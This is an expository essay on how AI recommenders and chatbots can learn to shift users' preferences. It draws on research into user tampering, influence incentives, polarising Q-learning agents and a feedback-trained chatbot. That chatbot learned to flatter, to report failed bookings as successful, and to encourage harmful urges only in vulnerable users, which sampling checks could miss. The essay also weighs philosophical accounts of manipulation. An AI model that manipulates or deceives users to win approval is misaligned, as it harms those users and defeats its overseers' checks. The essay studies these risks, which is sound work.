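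For the three models that changed, the full conversations had a much smaller effect than the profiles, at most 12 points. The profiles were summaries of those conversations, so they can't have contained more information, but they came with an instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information the model is given. When Bensal and colleagues varied the two separately, both increased sycophancy, and the content of the notes had a larger effect than the wording of the prompt.

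When the students asked for explanations of political topics, the explanations moved closer to a student's own views only if the model could infer those views accurately. The shift was roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

These studies measured how assistants answer, but not how the answers affect users over time. The experiments on personal advice described earlier suggest that an assistant's agreement can affect users, since replies that took people's side made them surer that they were right. Neither set of studies tested the whole sequence, from stored memory to greater agreement to a lasting change in the user.

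### How these findings fit together

The results seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. The null results for memory are mostly about feelings towards the chatbot and general well-being. In the stock experiment, people's decisions changed but their opinion of the AI did not, so a survey about closeness or trust would have missed the effect.

The agent's goal probably matters too. The relationship chatbot was instructed to help people explore a topic and let them guide the conversation, so it had no conclusion to promote. The AI in the stock experiment did, and it could use each personal detail to support that conclusion. But the political models also had positions to promote, and personal data helped them only slightly, perhaps because their listeners held firmer opinions than people choosing between three unfamiliar companies. The two studies' findings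 also conflict less than their main results suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues measured ratings on a 100-point scale, and Rahman and colleagues found no added effect on similar ratings, although their sample was far too small to detect a shift of 0.43 points.

The effect also depends on what the assistant remembers about the user. A note that the user works as a nurse gives the assistant little to agree with, while a note that the user holds a mistaken belief can bias its answer towards that belief. A trial that averages over all kinds of memories could therefore find little change even if a few of them have a strong effect.

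The trials may have been too short. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory still had little effect after a month, but the conversations totalled less than three and a half hours. Commercial assistants can draw on far longer histories. The chatbots in the two longer trials also weren't learning which replies brought people back or made them feel closer, so they lacked part of the feedback loop described earlier.

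### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would randomly assign new users to one of five conditions for at least several months:

1. No agent.
2. An agent with no memory and no instruction to personalise.
3. The same agent with the instruction but no information about the user.
4. An agent with the instruction and a profile that stays fixed after the first week.
5. An agent with the instruction and a memory that it keeps updating.

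Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of repeated use, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the instruction. The fourth group would show what a fixed profile adds, and the fifth would show what continued learning adds to that. In each group with an agent, half of the agents would have a position to promote, such as one of several equally good savings plans, and half would have none.

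The researchers would measure beliefs and choices as well as feelings about the agent. They would take these measurements away from the agent and with everyone's information held fixed, as in the test for a utility change. Afterwards, everyone with an agent would switch to the version without memory for some weeks, so the researchers could see which differences last.

The experiment would have to be large. The DeepMind trial was designed to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations with about 380 people in each group. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,570 people in each group, and testing whether the effect of memory depends on the agent's goal would require more. If the fifth group moved steadily away from the fourth, the agent's growing model of its users would be the cause. If all four groups with agents changed equally and the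 group without one did not, repeated use would be the cause.

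## Why an agent can gain by changing its user

Such an experiment could show that an agent's learning changes its users, but not that the agent benefits from the change. The earlier example with two video topics shows how an agent might benefit, because the agent got more clicks from the user whose taste moved. That agent followed its estimate without considering the extra clicks. An agent that considered them could choose videos because of how those videos would change the user.

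### Side effects and rewarded changes

Suppose a navigation app is rewarded for short journeys, and the fastest route takes a driver past a bakery every morning. If he develops a taste for croissants, that is a side effect, because the app's reward depends only on journey time. Now suppose a recommender is rewarded for a viewer's clicks over a year. If she comes to love crime series and clicks more often, the change in her increases the recommender's reward, whether or not the designers wanted it.

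An agent may fail to learn what its objective rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve the agent's score. The incentive is revealed if training would lead the agent to adopt that behaviour, given enough data and capacity, and hidden otherwise. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click cannot detect that today's video will bring more clicks next month.

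*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a test for whether an agent has learned to gain by changing its users. The test compares the agent's policy, its rule for picking an action in each situation, with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever lead to different recommendations, the agent exploits "user tampering". The navigation app does not, because it would choose the same roads either way.

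### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a well-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media programs typically maximise clicks, and one might expect them to do this by showing people what they like. Russell argues that they can do better by changing people so that their clicks become more predictable. His argument needs four premises, the last of which is easy to leave unstated:

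1. The agent's reward depends on how the user responds.
2. Some users bring in more reward than others because they are easier to satisfy or predict.
3. The agent's actions can move a user towards that condition.
4. The agent's training can discover those actions and gives it credit for their later results.

Designers often make an agent's reward depend on users' responses. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that recommenders usually take clicks or likes as their reward. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), Netflix moved from users' ratings to engagement and eventually to retention, which depends on what users want months later. These measures don't reflect how users came to be engaged. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that a system could completely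 overwrite someone's preferences and still count as performing well if that person stayed engaged.

The same paper gives two reasons why some users would be easier to satisfy. More content may exist for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than neutral ones. Predictability helps only when the agent can act on it; a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but useless to the agent. Suppose one viewer clicks on half of the videos about either of two topics, while another clicks on 90% of those about one topic and 10% of those about the other. If the agent shows both topics equally, it gets the same number of clicks from each viewer. Once it knows their tastes, it can get a 90% click rate from the second viewer but still only 50% from the first. It would therefore gain by giving the first viewer a strong preference, like the second viewer's, for either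 topic.

Russell adds that people with more extreme political views are more predictable. The general argument doesn't depend on this claim, because the agent would gain just as much from any other change that made its user equally predictable, such as a new passion for knitting. But his conclusion that these programs push people towards political extremes does depend on it, and also requires evidence that they have done so.

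The experiments described earlier give mixed support to the premise that an agent can change its users. The effects on habits and the wish for AI companionship were clearer than those on political attitudes. An agent can also change its average user by changing who uses it, without changing anyone's mind. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. A program that tracks only total clicks can't distinguish this from a change in individual readers' tastes.

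The premise about training is the hardest to assess, because whether it holds depends on how far ahead the agent plans and what it gives up to change the user.

### A model of a user whose values can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the argument into mathematical form. (Russell is one of the authors.) They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. It has a set of states, S, a set of actions, A, a rule, T, for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function, R, that scores each step. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, also includes the person whose reactions supply the reward:

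M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they would judge the agent's actions, and Θ is the set of all such states. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can score differently before and after the person changes their mind. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s when the person is in state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. The model does not separate beliefs from utilities, and a change in either can count as a change in θ.

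A recommender that maximises engagement scores each step by the user's reaction at the time. Over a planning horizon of H steps, its total is

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward.

People also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. To isolate its influence, the model compares each policy, π, with an inaction policy, π₀, that always does nothing. How the user would have changed under π₀ is the inaction baseline. If ξ stands for the sequence of cognitive states the user goes through, a policy influences the user when

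P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it moves the user off the baseline. If even one of them left the user on the baseline, the agent could achieve the maximum without influencing the user.

A feed has to show something, so it's hard to say what doing nothing would mean. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as an approximation. In one example in the 2024 paper, ordinary news counts as inaction, a choice the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. Using a feed in date order instead could change the measured influence.

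The definition also counts side effects. If every fastest route passes the bakery, the navigation app has an influence incentive even though its reward doesn't depend on the driver's tastes. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a broad definition because they don't think designers can assume side effects are harmless. Showing that an objective rewards the change itself requires a further comparison, like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans propose.

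### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example of the 2024 paper, an AI system gets its reward from the reactions of a user called Bob. It can either show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state when he reacts | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
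| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state, so the agent gets a total reward of 10H if it does nothing for H steps. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it gets a reward of −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100.

| Steps in the plan | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
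|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over more than two steps, pushing Bob scores higher than the alternative, and no mixture of the two actions does better. By his original values, ten steps of conspiracy theories would score −1,000, but the objective applies those values only once. The same numbers fit a fitness app that nudges a tired woman to exercise, which she welcomes once she has more energy, so they can't determine whether a person's earlier or later values should be used to judge the change.

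Bob's two selves disagree about what the agent should do, but an agent can gain from influence even when a user's two selves agree. In another example from the paper, a user in her original state gives the agent 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. In her influenced state, she gives 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but she scores either action 20 points higher once influenced. Influencing her therefore loses the agent 5 points now and raises its next score by 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

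### When a change pays for itself

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a finite, deterministic world in which the user has two possible cognitive states. In this world, the agent can reach a situation where a particular action moves the user permanently from the first state to the second. Let r₁ be the best long-run average reward per step that the agent can earn if it never changes the user, and r₂ the average it can earn after changing the user. If r₂ exceeds r₁ by more than some positive amount ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the planning horizon is long enough.

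In the proof, reaching the right situation and changing the user takes a fixed number of steps, so the agent can lose only a limited amount of reward on the way. After that it gains at every step, on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds the loss. For instance, if the agent loses 50 clicks while changing the user and then gets an extra 0.1 clicks a day, it makes up the loss after 500 days.

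The theorem gives no minimum length for the horizon, and for a small gain it could be longer than any company would plan for. It also requires a permanent change, so it does not strictly cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops influencing him. Real tastes often drift back too, as with hedonic adaptation. An agent would then have to keep renewing the change, and could lose more reward by doing so than it gains. With Bob, the agent comes out ahead because once influenced he rewards the system for showing him more.

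### How far ahead the agent plans

Shortening the planning horizon prevents some influences but not all. An agent can't learn a strategy that takes more steps than its training covers. If it takes 20 videos to change someone's mind about a subject, an agent that plans five videos ahead will not discover how to do it. A shorter horizon can also leave the agent with nothing to gain from an influence that is still possible, as it does for Bob when the plan has only two steps.

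But an agent with a short horizon also overlooks the reward it will later lose by influencing the user. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which attracts more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 3 points for showing a trusting reader clickbait and 2 for showing her ordinary news. After one piece of clickbait she no longer trusts the site, and the agent then earns 1 point for news and nothing for clickbait. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait and earns 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 points over ten steps. With news alone it would have earned 20. An agent that planned all ten steps would show news nine times and then clickbait once, for a total of 21.

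The short-sighted agent's objective rewarded the choice that changed its user, although the change later reduced the agent's reward. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons could also allow a system to discover slower strategies, such as encouraging addiction.

Some ways of influencing a user benefit the agent only at intermediate planning horizons. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that does nothing earns 1 point per step. An agent that changes the user loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off. Changing the user is the better plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse plan for all others. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence benefits the agent at every odd horizon and at no even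 one.

The 2022 simulations by Carroll and colleagues also suggest that a recommender can shift users' preferences even if it plans only one step at a time. They trained one recommender to maximise long-term engagement and another to maximise immediate engagement, for simulated users whose preferences could change. The long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and the short-term one did so less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the paper's measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one.

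### Short-sighted agents that learned to invest

Krueger and colleagues showed that designers' attempts to make an agent ignore the future may fail. They tested agents in a simple game with two moves, "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a whole point. An agent whose only goal is to maximize its current reward should always defect, and agents with ordinary training almost always did.

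Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many agents side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. None of them planned ahead, but those that happened to cooperate scored better when the loop compared them, so the loop copied them.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. Although it was set to count only immediate reward, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from the previous move.

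The same researchers built a simulated news service in which each article a user saw at the top of the page increased their interest in its topic. Users also became more likely to return if the article matched their interests and less likely if it didn't. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training with 20 agents made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests further and faster. The user base usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

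The outer loop did not always increase the change in users. When predictions were less than about 60% accurate, agents in the population changed users less than ordinary agents with the same accuracy did. Only the more accurate agents changed them more. The simulated users were bound to change, so the experiment shows how training can amplify a shift in users, but not how easily real people shift.

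A company could create an outer loop of this kind without meaning to. If it tests several short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one that retains the most users after three months, it selects for long-term effects that none of the recommenders can plan.

### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a Q-learning agent a longer horizon, in a setting where planning ahead could increase its reward. The agent made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. One of the five kinds of user, "strong left", began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds of article.

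Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. The agent had no explicit representation of users' opinions and saw only how users had responded to its recommendations.

With left-wing users, the agent learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. Once this had polarised them, it could recommend left-wing articles more successfully. It learned to exploit polarisation with every kind of user except centrists.

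A rough calculation shows why this benefits the agent. A strong left user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so the agent loses about 0.3 clicks each time it shows him a right-wing article instead. Over ten such articles, it would lose three clicks. If they raised his chance of clicking on left-wing articles to 75%, every left-wing article after that would bring an extra 0.35 clicks, and the agent would recover its losses within nine recommendations.

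The simulation shows that an agent can discover such a strategy if one exists. Whether one exists for real readers depends on the polarisation rule, which Kasirzadeh and Evans describe as greatly simplified. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy in a small problem like this. The deep-learning versions that large services need don't have that guarantee.

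A follow-up master's thesis, Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), considered operators who want to influence people. Sparr trained agents with rewards designed to encourage them to polarise or depolarise simulated users. He wrote that the thesis was not meant to prove that such manipulation was happening, or even possible with the technology of the time.

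### A chatbot trained on its users' approval

Language models can find ways to influence users that earn more reward within one or two replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to get a thumbs up from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

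| Setting | Starting prompts | Turns per conversation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 76,800 | 1 | Encourage harmful urges, such as drug use |
| Help with a booking | 12,800 | 2 | Report a failed booking as successful, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a harmful action | 25,600 | 2 | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | Agree strongly with the user's apparent view, however extreme |

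The chatbot had already been safety-trained, and at first it almost always behaved well, apart from some cases in the advice setting. It found better-rated replies through random variation, with no special method for exploring new strategies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues made most users independent-minded and the rest gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The trained chatbot also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy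 and toxic language.

Only the advice setting clearly rewarded the chatbot for changing what a user decided to do. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot gained by persuading users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the conversation ended after one reply, and the chatbot gained by telling users what they already wanted to hear. In the booking setting, it gained by giving users a false belief or discouraging them from booking. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that short-term approval rewards flattery and deception than that it rewards lasting changes in what people want.

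### Whether systems in use can do this

All these agents learned in environments where influencing the user was guaranteed to increase their reward. Real users respond less predictably, and showing people what they already like is a quick and dependable way to get clicks. The gain from changing them comes later and is probably smaller. A sceptic can accept Russell's first three premises and still doubt that ordinary training would ever teach an agent to change its users.

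Detecting a small change in users takes a lot of data, but not a prohibitive amount. Suppose one kind of video raises viewers' click rate a month later from 5% to 5.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a company would need about 750,000 later recommendations in each of two groups. A service with hundreds of millions of users could supply that many, though no single user could. Tracing the extra clicks back to the right video would be harder for a learning agent, because each person would have watched many other things in the meantime.

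This objection is strongest against slow influences that work through many small steps, and has little force against clickbait or flattery, which bring the agent reward immediately. Even an agent that plans only a short way ahead may have been through an outer training loop that selects for long-term results.

Some recommenders in use also plan further ahead than the objection assumes. According to Carroll and colleagues, by 2022 YouTube, Meta and others had led work on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning and had reported significant improvements in performance. Reinforcement learning can give an action credit for later rewards. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites similar work on retaining people on a short-video service with about a billion users.

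The 2022 paper said that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the 2024 paper still treated it as an open question whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies. The field experiments published in 2025 and 2026 don't answer that question, because they measured whether feeds changed people, not whether the feeds gained from it. For example, X's algorithm shifted some users' opinions, but the shift could have been a side effect of promoting posts that got a response. To find out, a company could train two versions of its recommender on the same data, give only one of them credit for later engagement, and compare what they recommend. If the version given that credit gave up immediate clicks to show people things that changed their tastes, that would be good evidence that it had learned to gain from the change.

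Chatbots offer a closer parallel to the experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Flattery can earn approval in a single reply, so the model didn't need to plan ahead. An assistant that remembers its users for months could learn slower kinds of influence if its developer also rewarded it for what users did weeks later, such as coming back or renewing a subscription.

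## When changing someone's preferences is wrong

An assistant rewarded for subscription renewals could earn more of them by making users feel unable to cope without it. It could also earn more by teaching users enough Spanish that they come to want to read Spanish novels. Both strategies change what users want and benefit the assistant, so neither fact can explain why only the first strategy seems wrong.

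People change one another's preferences all the time, often on purpose. Kanwal and Tran trace the practice back to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should shape desire through habit. They add that public health services consider it legitimate to try to reduce people's desire to smoke. Much of the value of teachers, therapists and friends comes from changing people's tastes and aims.

### Four cases and five tests

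Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. Four invented cases help to compare them:

- A pupil who finds Bach dull asks a music teacher for lessons. After a year of well-chosen pieces, she loves Bach.
- A man who avoids people out of anxiety asks a therapy chatbot for help. It sets him gradually harder tasks and explains each one, and he comes to want company.
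- A feed learns that angry political posts keep a reader scrolling, so it shows him more of them. At first he is uneasy about how much he dislikes people who vote the other way. A year later he despises them and is proud of it.
- A game offers a reward that grows with each day of play and drops to nothing after a missed day. The opening screen states the rule. One player comes to crave the reward and wishes she didn't.

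Most people would accept the teacher and the chatbot and object to the feed and the game. The table shows whether each test objects.

| Test: the influence is wrong if it ... | Music teacher | Therapy chatbot | Radicalising feed | Craving app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is hidden from the user | No | No | Yes | No |
| bypasses the user's reason | Partly | Partly | Mostly not | Yes |
| harms the user's interests | No | No | Depends on which values define them | Yes |
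| departs from the inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| violates the user's meta-preferences | No | No | Yes by his earlier ones, no by his later ones | Yes |

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They accept that manipulation can cost people money but think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy. This explains the objection to the feed, whose reader has no idea why he sees so many angry posts, but not the objection to the game, which shows its rule on the opening screen.

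Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects other cases of open manipulation. In one, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a worker competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of hoping she relapses. The game is similar, because the player's craving depends on her knowing exactly what she will lose. Hidden influence is also not always manipulation. A nurse who assists at an operation affects the patient without his noticing, but she has not manipulated him.

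Klenk grants that the hidden-influence view solves a real problem. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open. If manipulation can also be open, it is hard to say what is wrong with it when the target goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion when the target doesn't. His own solution is to define manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person a reason for it.

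Klenk's account fits an agent trained on clicks rather well, since the agent's reward is the same whether or not the reader has learned anything. But no program cares about reasons the way a teacher does, so to apply the account to the therapy chatbot, we would have to ask whether its designers made its choices depend on giving users good reasons or only on getting them to return.

### Influence that bypasses reason

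Another common view is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that the clearest examples, such as hypnosis and subliminal advertising, set a very strict standard. Guilt trips and peer pressure don't meet it, because they don't bypass deliberation completely, but most people call them manipulation.

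By this test, the game is wrong because it works largely by conditioning. The feed is harder to condemn, because the reader thinks about each post and may reason soundly from what he sees. Yet the simulated chatbot users described earlier reasoned perfectly and still became certain of falsehoods, because the chatbot had selected their evidence. The test also counts against the good cases, since part of the pupil's love of Bach may come from mere familiarity, and part of the anxious man's progress from getting used to company, rather than from any argument.

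Every order of posts in a feed has some effect on readers, but that does not justify choosing an order for its effect on them. Designers sometimes argue that non-rational influence is unavoidable because a feed has to put some post at the top, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

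### Harm, and what would have happened anyway

In *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper on robots that adapt to their users, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings mainly for the benefit of the system or its designers. Influence can be legitimate, they say, if it helps people towards their own aims, is open and lets them knowingly refuse it. The therapy chatbot could fail this standard without any change in its manner. A therapy robot designed to keep people engaged might stick to exercises they find comfortable and avoid the harder ones they need.

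Using harm as the only test raises two difficulties. First, a person's interests depend partly on his values, and his values are what has changed. The radicalised reader would say that the feed opened his eyes. (A test of the user's interests also leaves out harm to the people he despises, who may bear much of it.) Second, the test permits too much. An app that secretly trained someone to like vegetables would be good for his health, but he could still reasonably resent it. On the account given by Susser and his co-authors, his resentment is reasonable because the app interfered with his autonomy.

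The inaction baseline is how the user would have changed had the agent done nothing. Using it avoids questions about interests, but all four people depart from it. Without the chatbot, the anxious man might have grown lonelier every year, which is what he asked for help to prevent. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, says that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. An agent that kept everyone on the baseline would meet only the first requirement.

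A designer could choose a different comparison, such as the change a good human teacher would have caused, but would first have to decide what makes a teacher good. Designers can use the baseline to measure how much an agent has changed someone, but not to determine whether the change was wrong.

### What people want to want

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. They give no formula for telling these apart, but they argue that any ethical account will need to consider two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may notice his own racist instincts, for instance, and want to be rid of them. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences are changed. A person may want to become calmer and still object to an app that calms her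 with subliminal messages.

How someone's preferences are changed matters even when the person likes the result. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious influences interfere with autonomy because they prevent people from correctly explaining why they have their preferences. On this view, learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not.

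*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a remedy based on causal analysis alone will block welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. Causal analysis can show that a recommender changed a user's preferences, but not whether the user welcomed the change. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that preserved his tastes would leave him with a preference he doesn't want.

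The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues treated the preference shifts that random recommendations would cause as natural, and penalised a recommender for causing other shifts. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the definition of a natural shift inadequate, because it leaves out what users want to become.

To show what clicks leave out, they cross preferences with meta-preferences:

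| | The person likes the thing | The person dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that preference** | "Righteous-pleasure" | "Righteous-hatred" |
| **Dislikes having that preference** | "Guilty-pleasure" | "Guilty-hatred" |

A viewer who loves a trashy film and one who loves it but wishes she didn't may click on it equally often, so an agent needs evidence other than clicks to tell them apart. The daily limits that people set on their own apps in the phone experiment described earlier are one source. Ashton and Franklin suggest two more. A recommender that could predict how an item would change a user could ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn people before they watch. A recommender could also show a user the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether they fit the tastes she recognises as her own.

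The argument by Franklin and colleagues shows that a good remedy needs some knowledge of meta-preferences, but not that meta-preferences should always take priority. They say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who loves pop but vaguely feels that she ought to like opera has not asked to hear opera for a year.

### When the meta-preferences change too

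Judging by meta-preferences gives the right answer in three of the four cases. The pupil and the anxious man asked for the change, and the player wishes she could undo hers. The reader's case is harder because the feed changed his attitude to his own hostility, turning what the table calls guilty hatred into righteous hatred.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender required to obey meta-preferences could set out to change them so that they permit everything else it does. They leave open how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. A new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, while something as serious as a chronic illness might change that wish too. Stability offers limited protection against an agent that can influence someone for years, and nobody has measured how much a feed or a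 chatbot shifts meta-preferences.

Appealing to even higher-order preferences doesn't help, because the feed could also change any view the reader may once have had about which meta-preferences he ought to have.

Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences as limits on how far a system may change someone while trying to improve their well-being. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that people not regret the course of events as a whole, judged by the preferences they end up with. The proud reader's case meets this requirement. Another, inner coherence, limits conflict between a person's urges, goals and values. The game violates this limit because its player is at odds with herself. The reader, however, has less inner conflict once he stops being uneasy, so only his earlier discomfort counts against the feed. Kanwal and Tran also want people's changing values to have a sound basis in knowledge.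 A feed full of selected outrage is more likely to fail this requirement than the other two.

An agent could instead have to follow the meta-preferences the user had before using it. That would protect the user, but it would also hold people to views they had good reason to abandon. For example, a man brought up to think music sinful may be ashamed of enjoying it. If a friend persuades him that there is nothing to be ashamed of, few of us would say the friend should have been bound by his original shame.

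### Which self decides

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), an agent could serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but this wouldn't remove the problem. Informed preferences can also change, through drift, deliberate effort or a transforming experience. The agent then has to favour one version of the person over another, a choice philosophers discussed long before recommenders existed.

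Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Now he is older and no longer has this desire, although he thinks no less of poetry. If desires count equally whenever a person has them, his old ambition still gives him a reason to write poetry. Few people believe this, though many think they should provide for desires they will have only in the future.

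Richard Brandt described a case that counts against giving past desires any authority. A six-year-old decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster, but by fifty he dislikes them. It would be absurd to say that he owes the child a ride. One can reply that the child's wish depended on an unstated assumption that he would still enjoy it, whereas the poet's ambition did not. Even so, the example shows that a desire doesn't gain authority merely by coming first.

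Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case to involve an AI assistant. Their Derek longs to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but never gets round to it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score each further step in it at −10. An assistant that acted on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, against the preferences he had by then.

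L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choosing whether to have an experience that teaches people something they could not learn any other way and also changes what they care about most. Paul's examples include having a child and the imagined case of becoming a vampire. People facing such a choice can't assign the outcome a utility in an expected-utility calculation, because they don't know what it will be like for them or what preferences they will then judge it by. Paul suggests that they can still choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

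If Paul is right, asking for consent before a recommendation has a limit, because a user can agree to the change without being able to judge it. Critics reply that people can learn enough from others. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that such evidence can support reasonable expectations even about entirely new experiences. Someone wondering about parenthood, for example, can ask parents. This is a good answer for many choices, but less good where the experience itself produces the approval. If everyone who becomes a vampire recommends it, their approval may only be a result of the change. The same doubt applies to glowing reviews from people who have used a companion chatbot for a year.

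Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes a belief, but Elster was more interested in people who stop wanting what they can't have. He calls the result an adaptive preference. Unlike deliberate work on one's character, it forms unintentionally, as a way of reducing frustration. It also tends to reverse when the option returns, whereas a preference acquired by learning tends to last. For Elster, satisfying an adaptive preference is a poor sign that someone is well off.

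His account covers a kind of influence that the four cases don't. A music app that rarely offers choral music may leave a listener feeling that she never cared much for it, even though nobody has persuaded her of anything. Offering her choral music more often for a while would test whether her indifference was adaptive.

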